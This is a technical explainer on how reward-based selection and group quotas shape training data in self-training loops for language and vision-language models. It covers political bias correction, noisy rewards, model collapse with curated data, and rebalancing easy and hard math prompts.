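The value of r₂ therefore depends heavily on the threshold and on the model that produces the vectors, which Wang and colleagues don't name. Different models spread their similarities over different ranges, so a threshold of 0.5 can be hard to pass with one and easy with another. If nearly every candidate passes or fails, r₂ is the same for nearly all of them and the scheme ranks those by fluency alone.

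### What the similarity test stands in for

The developer wants to know whether a left-leaning article has received a left-leaning continuation. Wang and colleagues use similarity to the original article as a proxy, on the grounds that a continuation with similar content should also keep the article's leaning. They don't select with the classifier that labels continuations as left- or right-leaning because it also produces the right-lean score, so using it would amount to optimizing for the evaluation. The proxy can fail, since two outlets may cover the same event in similar words but with opposite slants.

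The test also applies to both groups. A continuation of a right-leaning article gets +1 for resembling what the right-leaning outlet published. The reward therefore pulls each group's responses towards that group's own human text, rather than pushing the model to the left. Any tilt towards the disadvantaged group comes from the quota.

The proxy is limited in practice because it needs a reference text for every prompt. In the news task, this is the next block of the published article, and in the preference task, the "ground truth" for creative writing is ChatGPT's own output. A user who asks a deployed assistant for a short story doesn't provide a reference text.

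This limits how far the results apply to live products. A developer with a human-written response to every prompt could often skip the sampling and train on those responses. In the uncorrected news runs, training on human-written text led to much less bias than training on generated text. The reward is most useful when there are no human-written responses, but r₂ can't be computed in this form without them.

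Wang and colleagues present the rules as replaceable. A developer could instead use a trained reward model, which scores a response without a reference. With that as the only rule and a weight of 1, the formula becomes ordinary reward-based selection. The quota would work as before. Whether the combination would still reduce bias depends on which responses the reward model has learned to score highly, and Wang and colleagues warn that badly designed rules can introduce bias.

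### Gaps in the pseudocode

Anyone implementing the scheme from the paper would have to make several decisions that affect the training data. Wang and colleagues give no reason for the factor of 1/4 in the quota. Replacing it with a general fraction c gives the disadvantaged group a share of (1 − c)(1 − r). An even split requires c = 1/6 at r = 0.4 and about 0.36 at r = 0.22, and 1/4 produces one only at r = 1/3. The factor of 1/4 keeps the share within nine percentage points of one half throughout the news schedule, which may be why they chose it. In the preference task, the same factor gives the disadvantaged group 60% at the starting ratio and more after that.

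The formula may also be missing a pair of brackets. If the factor were meant to apply to the sum, so that L_a = (|X_a| + |X_d|)/4, the disadvantaged group would receive 75% of the data in every generation, regardless of r. The quotas above use the formula as printed.

The stopping condition for the passes can't be right as printed. It ends the loop when L_d − |D_temp|/|X_d| is zero, where D_temp holds the disadvantaged group's examples selected so far. The fraction in that expression is just the number of completed passes, so at r = 0.22 the loop would stop after 2,925 passes, although each article has only seven candidates. The likely intention is

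floor((L_d − |D_temp|)/|X_d|) = 0

which stops when fewer places remain than there are prompts. At r = 0.22, the first pass leaves 1,825 places, enough for another pass over 1,100 articles. The second leaves 725, and the loop ends. This version also agrees with the formula for k_d.

The most consequential gap is that the pseudocode fills those last places with randomly selected examples without specifying what to select them from. The developer might choose articles at random and take the next-best continuation of each, which would be F for the article in the table. Another option is to draw from everything left in the pool, which for that article means F, B, D, E or G, four of which failed the similarity test. Drawing from the examples already selected would add exact copies. The formula for k_d slightly favors the first reading, because it allows for only one extra response per prompt.

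The effect varies between generations. At r = 0.4, places filled at random make up 11% of the disadvantaged group's examples, and at r = 0.22 they make up 25%. At r = 0.28, one full pass fills 1,400 of the 2,700 places and the remaining 1,300 are too few for a second pass, so nearly half of the group's examples would come from the unspecified pool. If that pool is everything left over, on average a fifth of those 1,300 would be the lowest-scoring of an article's six candidates, and the reward would influence the disadvantaged group much less than the method's description suggests.

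Wang and colleagues released their code in the public repository UCSC-REAL/SCPL, where the scheme is called "reweight" and is one of four mitigation methods. The repository's front page gives the commands for running it but does not explain the quota or the random remainder. It lists one selection script for news and another for the mathematics and preference tasks, so the rule may differ between tasks.

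## How group quotas and reward ranking affect each other

A developer can rank a response against other responses to the same prompt, against others from its group, or against every response in the generation. Any ranking that compares responses from different groups also determines how much of the training data each group supplies.

### Four ways to choose from the same candidates

Wang and colleagues compare their scheme with three simpler selection rules. In "vanilla rejection sampling", the developer scores each news continuation on political leaning, fluency, similarity to the real article and sentiment, then picks at random among the continuations whose total score is above zero. "Top per prompt" keeps the highest-scoring continuation for each prompt. "Top overall" pools the continuations for all n prompts and keeps the n with the highest scores.

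Selecting the top response for each prompt keeps the groups' shares the same as among the prompts, because every prompt supplies one response. Vanilla rejection sampling also preserves these shares, but only because Wang and colleagues keep a response to every prompt even when none passes.

Under top overall, differences in reward set the shares. Suppose 40% of the candidates come from the disadvantaged group and the developer samples four per prompt, so that keeping n responses means keeping the top quarter. Let the rewards in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 for the advantaged group and −0.5 for the disadvantaged one. The cutoff c that admits a quarter of all candidates satisfies

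0.6·Q(c) + 0.4·Q(c + 0.5) = 0.25

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The solution is c ≈ 0.50. About 31% of the advantaged group's candidates clear it but only 16% of the disadvantaged group's, whose share of the training data therefore falls from 40% to about 26%. Sampling more candidates makes this worse: with twenty per prompt, the developer keeps the top 5% and the share falls to about 19%.

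A quota prevents this by giving each group its own cutoff. The table compares the rules in the same example, assuming that all rewards are independent:

| Rule | Disadvantaged share | Average reward of the responses kept |
|---|---|---|
| Best response per prompt | 40% | 0.83 |
| Best n overall | 26% | 1.11 |
| 40% quota, best responses in each group | 40% | 1.07 |
| 50% quota, best responses in each group | 50% | 1.00 |

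Holding the disadvantaged group at 40% lowers the reward of the selected responses by only 0.04 of a standard deviation compared with ranking all responses together. Requiring a response from every prompt lowers it far more, because some prompts have no good candidate while others have several. But it also keeps the harder articles in the training data.

Wang and colleagues' scheme combines a group quota with ranking inside each prompt, so it gives up some reward to gain variety. Their actual rewards fall into two clusters rather than a normal distribution, depending on whether a continuation passes the test of similarity to the real article. With top-overall selection, a group's share would depend first on how often its continuations pass, and on fluency only if more continuations pass than can be selected.

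### What it costs to fill a quota

When a group's quota exceeds its number of prompts, the developer also has to keep second-best and third-best responses. Order statistics, the values of a sample sorted by size, can be used to estimate how much this lowers the average reward. The best of four draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.03. With seven draws, the best averages 1.35, the second 0.76 and the third 0.35.

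In the news task at r = 0.22, the disadvantaged group's 2,925 places go to the best and second-best continuations of all 1,100 articles, plus 725 more. If those 725 are third-best continuations, the average reward is

(1,100 × 1.35 + 1,100 × 0.76 + 725 × 0.35) / 2,925 ≈ 0.88

The advantaged group keeps only the best of four, so its average stays at 1.03. The next table shows how the disadvantaged group's average changes with r. Averages are in standard deviations above each group's own mean. The step that fills the remaining places is unclear, so the last two columns show results under its two main readings.

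| r | Candidates per prompt | Kept per prompt | Fraction kept | Average, next-best responses fill the last places | Average, random leftovers fill them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 6 | 1.13 | 19% | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| 0.34 | 6 | 1.46 | 24% | 1.07 | 0.79 |
| 0.28 | 6 | 1.93 | 32% | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| 0.22 | 7 | 2.66 | 38% | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 14.25 | 75% | 0.40 | 0.39 |

At r = 0.4, selection is stricter for the disadvantaged group than for the advantaged one, because the developer samples six candidates for each of the disadvantaged group's prompts and usually keeps one. By r = 0.28, selection is stricter for the advantaged group. At r = 0.05, which is below the range of the news schedule, the ranking would have little effect.

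The fraction kept also limits how many failing continuations the similarity test can exclude. If 30% of the continuations of left-leaning articles pass the test and the developer keeps 38%, at least a fifth of those kept must have failed it.

The developer could keep the ranking selective by sampling four candidates for every place, so that about a quarter are kept. At r = 0.22, this would take about 11 continuations per article instead of 7, or 4,400 more in total, and would raise the average reward from 0.88 to about 1.18. The number of candidates would remain manageable at any r, because the disadvantaged group never gets more than three quarters of the 5,000 places and so never needs more than about 15,000 candidates.

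A developer could also copy the best response to each prompt until the quota is full. The average at r = 0.22 would then be 1.35, but the copies would add no variety.

### When the reward is noisier for one group

So far the reward has measured quality perfectly. In practice it is an estimate, and it may be less accurate for one group than for the other, for instance because a trained reward model has seen fewer examples from that group. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, studied this problem for hiring and college admission. Each candidate has a true quality W, and the selector sees

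Ŵ = W + σ_G·ε

where ε is standard normal noise and σ_G depends on the candidate's group. True quality has the same normal distribution in both groups.

If the selector ranks everyone by Ŵ and keeps fewer than half, the group with the noisier estimates gets more than its proportional share. Its estimates are more spread out, so more of them are very high, though many of those are high only because of error. If the selector keeps more than half, this group gets less than its share because it also has more very low estimates. Emelianov and colleagues prove that selecting both groups at the same rate always gives a higher average true quality than ranking everyone together, unless the selector keeps exactly half, when both methods give the same result.

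The next table applies their model to the earlier example. True quality now has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The disadvantaged group again supplies 40% of the candidates, and the developer keeps a quarter of all candidates. One group's rewards are exact, and the other's contain enough noise to double their standard deviation.

| | Disadvantaged group's rewards are noisy | Advantaged group's rewards are noisy |
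|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged share, ranking overall | 53% | 26% |
| Average true quality, ranking overall | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Average true quality, 40% quota | 1.02 | 0.89 |
| Disadvantaged share that maximises quality | 26% | 53% |
| Maximum average quality | 1.04 | 0.91 |

A 40% quota improves quality whichever group's rewards are noisy, but a larger one may not. If the disadvantaged group's rewards are noisy, a 60% quota lowers average quality to 0.90, below the result of ranking all samples together. If the advantaged group's rewards are noisy, the best quota gives the disadvantaged group more than its proportional share. Wang and colleagues' rule sets the quota from the numbers of prompts alone, so the quota doesn't depend on which group's rewards are noisy.

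The result reverses if the selector knows how noisy each group's estimates are. In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2021) consider a selector who ranks candidates by their expected true quality:

E[W | Ŵ] = μ + η²/(η² + σ_G²) · (Ŵ − μ)

where μ and η² are the mean and variance of true quality. The noisier the estimate, the more this formula pulls it towards the mean, so few candidates from the noisy group reach the top. That ranking already gives the highest expected quality available, and any quota that changes it lowers the average. The loss can be small: in the table's first column, it is the difference between 1.04 and 1.02.

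How the developer builds the reward determines which case applies to a language model. Fixed rules, such as a fluency detector plus a similarity threshold, don't pull uncertain scores toward the average, so a quota could improve average quality. A reward model trained to predict human ratings tends to give scores near the average when it has little information. This makes it more like the informed selector, so a quota is more likely to lower quality somewhat.

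True differences in quality between groups also make a quota less useful. In the example where rewards are exact and the disadvantaged group's mean is half a standard deviation lower, holding that group at 40% reduces average true quality from 1.11 to 1.07. If the advantaged group's rewards are also noisy, as in the table's second column, the same quota raises the average from 0.65 to 0.69. So a proportional quota helps when overall ranking loses more from noise than it gains from the true difference.

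Emelianov and colleagues found a similar balance using the scores of 384,977 students who took India's engineering entrance exam in 2009. Men had a higher average score and more of the top scores. The researchers treated the scores as true quality and added artificial noise. When the noise was similar for men and women, selecting both at the same rate lowered the average quality of those selected by about 2% for small selections. When the noise was much greater for women, equal selection rates raised average quality by up to about 30%. Because the noise was artificial, these results test the theory on realistic scores but don't measure bias in the exam.

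They also studied two-stage selection, where the selector makes a shortlist and then learns each candidate's true quality. Equal selection rates at the first stage could lead to a larger final gap between the groups than having no quota. A developer who sets a quota and then applies another filter, such as a check for errors, would therefore need to recount the samples in each group after that filter.

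Standardising rewards within each group to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 has much the same effect as a proportional quota. If the rewards are normally distributed, a common cutoff then selects the same fraction of each group. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) uses this adjustment in a model of college admissions where the noise differs by group. But standardising doesn't make a noisy reward more informative, and the responses selected from the group with noisier rewards will still be worse on average.

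Noise has a smaller role in a later model from *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau, 2022), in which candidates choose how much effort to make. If effort is more burdensome for one group, that difference alone determines the inequality. This matters for job applicants, but sampled responses involve no choice of effort, so the earlier model fits them better.

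### What happens when selection repeats

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) derives the long-run effect of repeating reward-based selection in every generation of a training loop. Its motivating example is an image generator that offers four pictures for a prompt and lets the user choose one to enlarge. If the chosen pictures end up in the next model's training data, users have unintentionally selected that data.

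In their model, a user sees K independent samples x₁, …, x_K and picks x_k with probability

e^(r(x_k)) / (e^(r(x₁)) + … + e^(r(x_K)))

where r(x) is the reward. If the next model learns the distribution of the picks perfectly, the probability of output x changes by a factor H:

p_(t+1)(x) = p_t(x) · H(x)

H(x) = E[ K·e^(r(x)) / (e^(r(x)) + e^(r(x₁)) + … + e^(r(x_(K−1)))) ]

The average is over the K − 1 other samples that x might compete with. H is above 1 for outputs that usually beat their competitors and below 1 for those that usually lose. H cannot exceed K, so using few candidates limits how far the model can move in one generation.

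For example, suppose a model produces two kinds of output equally often, and users are twice as likely to pick one kind when they see both. With K = 2, the preferred kind's share rises from 50% to 58% in one generation. With larger K, its share after one generation approaches 67%.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^(r(x)) rises in every generation by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var(e^(r(x))) / e^(r*)

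where r* is the highest reward that the first model can reach. Progress continues as long as the outputs differ in reward, because the variance is then above zero. The process can only settle when all outputs have the same reward, and the proof shows that this reward is r*. If the first model gives some probability to outputs with the maximum reward, the loop converges to the first model's distribution restricted to those outputs. Everything else disappears.

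The theorem assumes a perfect fit, unlimited data and a reward that never changes. The experiments suggest the tendency holds even without a perfect fit. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as planes and cats. In each round they generated 50,000 images, selected 2,500 by reward and retrained. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed a plane, planes came to dominate the generated images within ten rounds.

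In their other experiment, which is closer to the problem of prompt groups, they rewarded images for the classifier's confidence, whichever class it chose. That reward doesn't explicitly favor any class, but the class shares grew more and more unequal because the classifier tends to be more confident about some classes than others. Ranking all of a language model's samples together, rather than within each group, carries the same risk. A fluency score that doesn't measure political content can still shift the political mix if the model writes more fluently in one group's style.

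### What real data adds

Mixing in real data changes the outcome. If a fraction α of each training set comes from a fixed reference distribution p_ref, such as human data, the update becomes

p_(t+1)(x) = α·p_ref(x) + (1 − α)·p_t(x)·H(x)

The second term can't be negative, so no output's probability can fall below α times its value in the reference data. The same limit applies to a whole group. If 20% of the training data is real and 40% of that comes from the disadvantaged group, the group's share can't fall below 8%, however strongly selection works against it. That minimum is low, but the limit on individual outputs also protects variety within each group.

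Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop stays within a fixed distance of the reference data if α, the share of real data, exceeds 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of candidates, while the average of e^(r(x)) still ends up above its value in the reference data. With four candidates, that means more than 75% real data. In their experiment with the confidence reward, training on two-thirds real data kept the ten classes roughly equal, and the average reward rose before levelling off.

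*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that adding real data moved the class shares back towards those of the real images, but a limited amount did not protect the training loop when someone deliberately made misleading selections. The composition of the reference data also matters, and Wei and colleagues give an algorithm that chooses composition and quantity together to steer the loop towards a desired outcome.

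### When people have different tastes

Ferbach and colleagues assume that everyone shares one reward function. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, add a random term ε(x) for differences in taste, so that an output's weight in the choice is e^(r(x) + ε(x)). As the number of candidates grows, only the average weight matters:

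Q(x) = e^(r(x)) · E[e^(ε(x))]

Without reference data, the loop still converges to the outputs with the highest Q, so differences in taste do not preserve variety in this model. The loop can even favor divisive outputs, because the exponential in Q gives extra weight to strong approval. An output that everyone rates 1 has Q = e¹ ≈ 2.7. If half the people rate another output 2 and the other half rate it 0, its average rating is also 1, but its Q is (e² + e⁰)/2 ≈ 4.2, so the loop favors it over the first.

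This conclusion depends on how the model represents taste. Zhao and colleagues draw the random term independently for each candidate, as though a different person judged each one. Real users usually compare all the candidates by their own taste, which can preserve variety. Suppose half the users give one kind of output twice the weight of another, and the other half do the reverse. If one kind becomes very rare, the users who prefer it pick each candidate of that kind about twice as often as an average candidate, and the others pick it about half as often. With many candidates, the rare kind's share grows by a factor of (2 + ½)/2 = 1.25 in the next generation, which moves the loop back towards an even split. A single reward model trained on everyone's pooled ratings would lose this protection against falling variety.

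Zhao and colleagues also show that when a loop has no reference data and two kinds of output have almost equal rewards, a tiny change in the reward can determine which one takes over and which disappears. With enough reference data, a small change in the reward has only a small effect. For four candidates and 80% reference data, changing every reward by at most 0.02 can't change any group's share by more than 2 percentage points, however long the loop runs.

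They prove convergence under the same condition on α that Ferbach and colleagues used, which gets stricter as K grows. Yet in the limit of infinitely many candidates, any positive amount of reference data is enough, provided the first model can already produce the highest-scoring outputs. The condition for finite K is therefore probably stricter than necessary, but it is an open question whether the loop always converges with less reference data.

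### What a quota changes in this process

These theorems don't include quotas, but adding one is straightforward. Suppose the developer fixes each group's share at s_G and compares outputs only within their own group. For an output x in group G, the update is then

p_(t+1)(x) = s_G · p_t(x | G) · H_G(x)

where p_t(x | G) is the probability of x among the group's outputs, and H_G has the same form as H but includes only competitors from that group. Dividing both sides by s_G gives

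p_(t+1)(x | G) = p_t(x | G) · H_G(x)

The quota determines how much of the data each group supplies, but it doesn't affect selection within the group. Ferbach and colleagues' theorem therefore applies to each group separately. Every group keeps its share, while its outputs converge to those with the highest reward that the group can reach. In the image experiment, quotas would have kept each class at 10%, but the cats would still have become increasingly like those the classifier found easiest to recognise.

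For a language model, the quota applies to prompts, and the ranking applies to the responses to each prompt. Zhao and colleagues note that their results then hold for each prompt separately. So if the model's fit were perfect, changing the number of prompts from each group would not affect the responses, much as in Hardt's analysis. A quota helps in practice because a real model has limited data and one set of parameters for both groups, which makes its fit imperfect.

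A quota affects concentration indirectly, through the number of continuations the developer keeps per prompt. Suppose a fifth of the continuations in each group have a plain style that always outranks the rest. In the advantaged group, the developer keeps the best of every four, and the plain style's share of the training data rises from 20% to 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%. If the next model reproduces that share, another round of selection raises it to 97%. At r = 0.22, the developer keeps 2.66 of every seven continuations in the disadvantaged group, and the plain style's share rises to 49% and then 91%. The larger quota slows the loss of variety about as much as it weakens the reward's effect, but does not prevent that loss.

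If the developer tests responses and picks at random among those that pass, selection removes the failures but leaves the proportions among the passing responses unchanged. Once the model produces only passing responses, selection has no further effect. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, use a fluency score to rank the responses that pass the similarity test. Picking at random among the passing responses within each group's quota would keep more variety but make the training data less fluent.

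## Rebalancing easy and hard prompts

Many mathematics and coding problems have answers that a program can check, so a developer can train only on correct responses. This filter removes much of the data for prompts the model usually fails, so those prompts are the disadvantaged group. Wang and colleagues' uncorrected mathematics loop had no such filter.

Suppose a developer has 3,000 easy prompts, which the model answers correctly 80% of the time, and 2,000 hard ones, which it answers correctly 20% of the time. Four samples per prompt yield 9,600 correct responses to the easy prompts and 1,600 to the hard ones. Hard prompts make up 40% of the total but supply only 14% of the training data.

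Keeping one correct response per solved prompt raises the share of hard examples to 28%. Nearly every easy prompt has a correct response, but only 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59% of the hard ones do, so the training set contains 2,995 easy examples and 1,181 hard ones. Discarding or copying responses can't add the other 819 hard prompts to the training set, because they have no correct responses.

### How the imbalance grows

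If the prompts stay the same in every generation, the balance of the data changes only through the success rates, p_e for easy prompts and p_h for hard ones:

hard examples / easy examples = (2,000/3,000) · (p_h/p_e)

The hard share therefore shrinks if training improves the success rate on easy prompts by a larger factor than the rate on hard prompts. If the next generation succeeds on 90% of easy prompts and 20% of hard ones, the hard share falls from 14% to 13%. With the easy rate still at 90%, the hard share falls to 10% if the hard rate drops to 15%, and rises to 23% if the hard rate reaches 40%. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so the imbalance eventually eases if the model keeps getting better at hard prompts.

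In practice the imbalance tends to persist. In *AdaSTaR*, Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) counted how often a model trained on each of a set of science questions. Over ten generations, it trained on easier questions 10 to 13 times and on challenging ones once or twice. Across six datasets, 72.4% of the questions in the least-trained quarter were still in that quarter three generations later.

Guo, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Counteracting the Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, report that the gap also widens in large vision-language models (LVLMs), which answer questions about images. The Matthew effect is the sociologist Robert Merton's name for the rich getting richer. Over the generations, prompts that the model answered correctly in all four attempts took up more of the training data, while those with one success in four took up less. This is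 weaker evidence of a widening gap than it seems, because a prompt that improves from one success to four moves from the second category to the first, so a model that was learning its hard prompts would produce the same pattern.

Their measurements of response length are more worrying. For the hardest fifth of problems, the average response shrank by 56.5% over five generations, to 136 tokens, while responses to the easiest problems stayed about the same length. The hardest problems had the longest responses at the start and the shortest at the end, although they presumably needed the most reasoning.

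A lack of hard prompts in the training data seems to limit a model's improvement. Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, ran self-training loops on mathematics in which performance stopped improving after about three generations. When they added a human-written solution for each prompt the model had failed, performance rose at every number of samples they tried. But this also added human data, so the improvement can't be attributed to balance alone.

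### Quotas on correct responses

The simplest quota is a cap on the number of correct responses per prompt. *Beyond Human Data* (2023), a study of self-training with Google's PaLM 2 models, used such a cap. A cap reduces the advantage of easy prompts but adds no correct responses for hard ones.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, instead kept sampling until each prompt had a set number of correct responses. They had found that a widely used collection of generated solutions contained no new response for just over half of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. They tried two rules for m_i, the number of correct responses to collect for prompt i:

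- Uniform: m_i = k_u, the same for every prompt.
- Prop2Diff: m_i = k_p · f_i, where f_i is the share of the model's attempts that fail, scaled so that the hardest prompts receive k_p. Every prompt gets at least one response.

Setting k_u to 40 and k_p to 192 produced two datasets of about 590,000 examples each. Filling a quota of m_i correct responses for a prompt with success rate p takes m_i/p samples on average, so a quota of 40 takes 50 samples at an 80% success rate and 4,000 at 1%. A maximum number of samples per prompt kept the sampling from running indefinitely.

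In *DAST*, Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2025) controlled the number of samples instead of the number of correct responses. They multiplied the usual number of samples by 1 for prompts with a success rate of at least 80%, by 3 for those between 40% and 80%, and by 5 for the rest, including prompts the model had never solved. This keeps the amount of sampling predictable but doesn't guarantee any correct responses. If the usual number is four, a prompt with a 5% success rate gets 20 samples, and there is a 36% chance that all of them are wrong.

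The next table applies these rules to the example above. The last two rows are for a developer who wants as many examples as in the first row.

| Rule | Easy examples | Hard examples | Hard share | Samples drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every correct response | 9,600 | 1,600 | 14% | 20,000 |
| At most two per prompt | 5,914 | 1,542 | 21% | 20,000 |
| At most one per prompt | 2,995 | 1,181 | 28% | 20,000 |
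| Sample multipliers of 1 and 5 | 9,600 | 8,000 | 45% | 52,000 |
| Same number per prompt | 6,720 | 4,480 | 40% | 30,800 |
| Proportional to failure rate | 3,055 | 8,145 | 73% | 44,500 |

Tong and colleagues fine-tuned four models on responses that were all written by a separate model, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, rather than running a self-training loop. The comparison dataset came from the same model and was the same size, but used ordinary rejection sampling, so this is a clean test of the quotas. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent, and the change in points under each quota.

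| Fine-tuned model | Ordinary rejection sampling | Uniform | Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3 | +3.1 | +4.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2 | +3.5 | +4.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3 | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |

The two stronger models gained about a point or less. Tong and colleagues suspect that these models had already learned most of what they could from the problems, so new problems would have helped more than new responses. Prop2Diff, which favors hard prompts, lowered the accuracy of all four models on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic, by 0.6 to 1.4 points. Uniform didn't lower it for any of them.

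Hard prompts need more than minimal coverage in the training data. When Tong and colleagues added at least one correct response per prompt to the ordinary dataset, accuracy on MATH barely improved. Easy prompts needed much less coverage. In small datasets built with Prop2Diff, guaranteeing each easy prompt one response raised accuracy on GSM8K by about 8 points.

Xue and colleagues tested their multipliers in an actual self-training loop with Llama-3.1-8B, adding the original human-written solutions to the training set in every generation. For a fixed amount of data, a balanced mix of difficulty levels worked better than one with more hard examples. The researchers suggest that too many hard examples can make a model worse at simple problems, which fits the losses on GSM8K.

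### Four strategies for vision-language models

Guo and colleagues compared four ways to rebalance the same loop. In each generation, the model samples K responses to every prompt, and k_i of those for prompt i are correct. The strategies then change the training set as follows:

- Threshold clipping keeps min(k_i, L) of the correct responses, chosen at random, with L = 4.
- Repeat-based padding copies the correct responses in turn until there are K examples for the prompt.
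- Adaptive-weighted resampling draws another K − k_i samples and adds the correct ones.
- Guided resampling applies to solved prompts with k_i < L. It splits a correct response into S = 4 steps, has the model continue from different points, and adds the continuations that reach the right answer.

Padding gives every solved prompt the same weight, so in the running example the hard share would be 28%, as with one response per prompt. Adaptive resampling changes the balance less. At success rate p, the expected number of correct responses rises from Kp to

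Kp + K(1 − p)p = Kp(2 − p)

which is never more than double the original number. The hard share in the example rises only from 14% to 20%.

The experiments used two models, Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct and InternVL2.5-4B, and 7,183 training problems, mostly in geometry. Each of the five generations started again from the base model. Guo and colleagues tested on 797 problems from the same sources and on two outside benchmarks, MathVerse and We-Math. This table gives the average accuracy on all three after the last generation, in percent:

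| Model and K | Uncorrected | Clipping | Padding | Adaptive | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, K = 8 | 40.98 | 41.78 | 42.78 | 42.47 | 42.33 |
| Qwen2-VL, K = 16 | 41.36 | 42.43 | 42.28 | 41.96 | 43.94 |
| InternVL2.5, K = 8 | 48.32 | 49.36 | 49.99 | 49.11 | 50.84 |
| InternVL2.5, K = 16 | 49.60 | 47.94 | 51.86 | 49.08 | 50.03 |
| Average gain | | +0.3 | +1.7 | +0.6 | +1.7 |

Padding and guided resampling helped in all four settings. Clipping and adaptive resampling made InternVL2.5 slightly worse at K = 16. Each average has a sampling error of nearly a point, so the consistent gains from padding and guided resampling are better evidence than any single gain.

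The abstract reports an average gain of 3.86 points, which is much larger than any gain in the table. That figure matches the average gain from the best strategy in each setting on the 797 familiar problems alone. A developer who had to choose one strategy in advance should expect a smaller gain.

Favoring the hard prompts further didn't help here either. One variant gave each solved prompt K − k_i examples, so that prompts with fewer successes counted for more. It averaged 41.71% on Qwen2-VL at K = 16, while padding averaged 42.28%. Dropping every prompt the model always solved gave 41.27%, slightly below the uncorrected loop.

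Padding can also repeat the same response too many times. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues pooled the samples from all five generations, 80 per prompt, and trained Qwen2-VL on the correct ones. Accuracy was 41.33% without rebalancing, 40.48% with clipping and 39.00% with padding. With padding, a prompt with one correct response in 80 would appear 80 times with that response, which encourages the model to memorise it. In the same test on InternVL2.5, with 40 samples per prompt, both strategies helped.

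Even after padding, the hardest problems were still heavily underrepresented. Guo and colleagues had sorted the problems into five difficulty levels of roughly equal size. At K = 16, padding cut the easiest level's share of Qwen2-VL's training data from 51.1% to 24.8% and raised the hardest level's from 1.5% to 6.6%. Since padding gives each solved prompt equal weight, the hardest level must have had only about a quarter as many solved prompts as the easiest.

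### Where extra samples help most

Samples spent on the hardest prompts are not available for others. Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *HS-STaR*, tested which prompts make the best use of them. With an average budget of eight samples per problem, they drew three for every problem and used the results to sort the problems into easy, hard and boundary ones, where boundary means near the limit of the model's ability. They then spent the remaining samples on one or more of those categories. After three generations, Qwen2.5-7B had these average accuracies on seven mathematics benchmarks:

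| Problems that received the remaining samples | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All, equally | 45.7 |
| Easy only | 44.2 |
| Hard only | 42.2 |
| Boundary and hard | 46.0 |
| Boundary only | 47.5 |

Concentrating on hard problems worked worse than not adjusting for difficulty. The training method may be part of the reason, because it learns from pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. A problem with no correct response yields no pairs, however many samples are drawn, and in the "hard only" run the other problems had only three samples each to form pairs from. Fine-tuning on correct responses doesn't need incorrect ones, so the result may not fully apply to it.

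A correct answer to a hard prompt may also rest on bad reasoning. Suppose that in the running example 5% of all samples reach the right answer by flawed reasoning, on easy and hard prompts alike. These flawed samples make up a sixteenth of the correct responses to easy prompts but a quarter of those to hard prompts. The flawed share of the training set is then about 9% if the developer keeps every correct response, 14% under the uniform quota and 20% under the quota proportional to failure.

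When Koh and colleagues gave priority to challenging questions, flawed reasoning behind correct answers increased by 9% on average, as judged by GPT-4o. To correct this, they adjust the mix of questions to the model's ability. Their algorithm puts the questions it has sampled least recently at the front of a queue and breaks ties by taking the hardest first. While the model is weak, most of the easier questions just sampled stay near the front and soon come up again. This adds easier questions to the early generations, and the effect fades as accuracy improves. The full method had the best accuracy on all six benchmarks and used 58.6% less training compute on average than the most accurate alternative.

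A similar question arises in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the model learns from whether its responses pass a check. Common versions compare several responses to the same prompt, so the model learns nothing from a prompt if they are all right or all wrong. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) therefore drops prompts early if they look unlikely to produce mixed results. If a prompt's success rate is p, the variance of its pass-or-fail reward is p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) gives the most samples to prompts near that point. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, predict each prompt's success rate and divide the samples to make the updates less noisy. Their method outperformed equal allocation on multiple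 benchmarks.

Other work gives more samples to hard prompts to improve the chance of finding a correct response. *DARE* (2026) does this for prompts above a difficulty threshold, and *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) favors prompts where one more success would be most useful. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) instead runs a short pilot, then keeps hard prompts with rare successes, because they may soon become more informative, and drops prompts that are almost solved.

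The disagreement is mostly about prompts with very low success rates. Eight samples include both successes and failures 99% of the time when the success rate p is 0.5 and 83% of the time when p = 0.2, but only 8% of the time when p = 0.01. Quadrupling the samples at p = 0.01 raises that to 28%, so most of the extra effort is still wasted. *Harder Is Better* also finds that a widely used algorithm makes smaller updates for harder questions, so equal numbers of samples don't give prompts equal influence.

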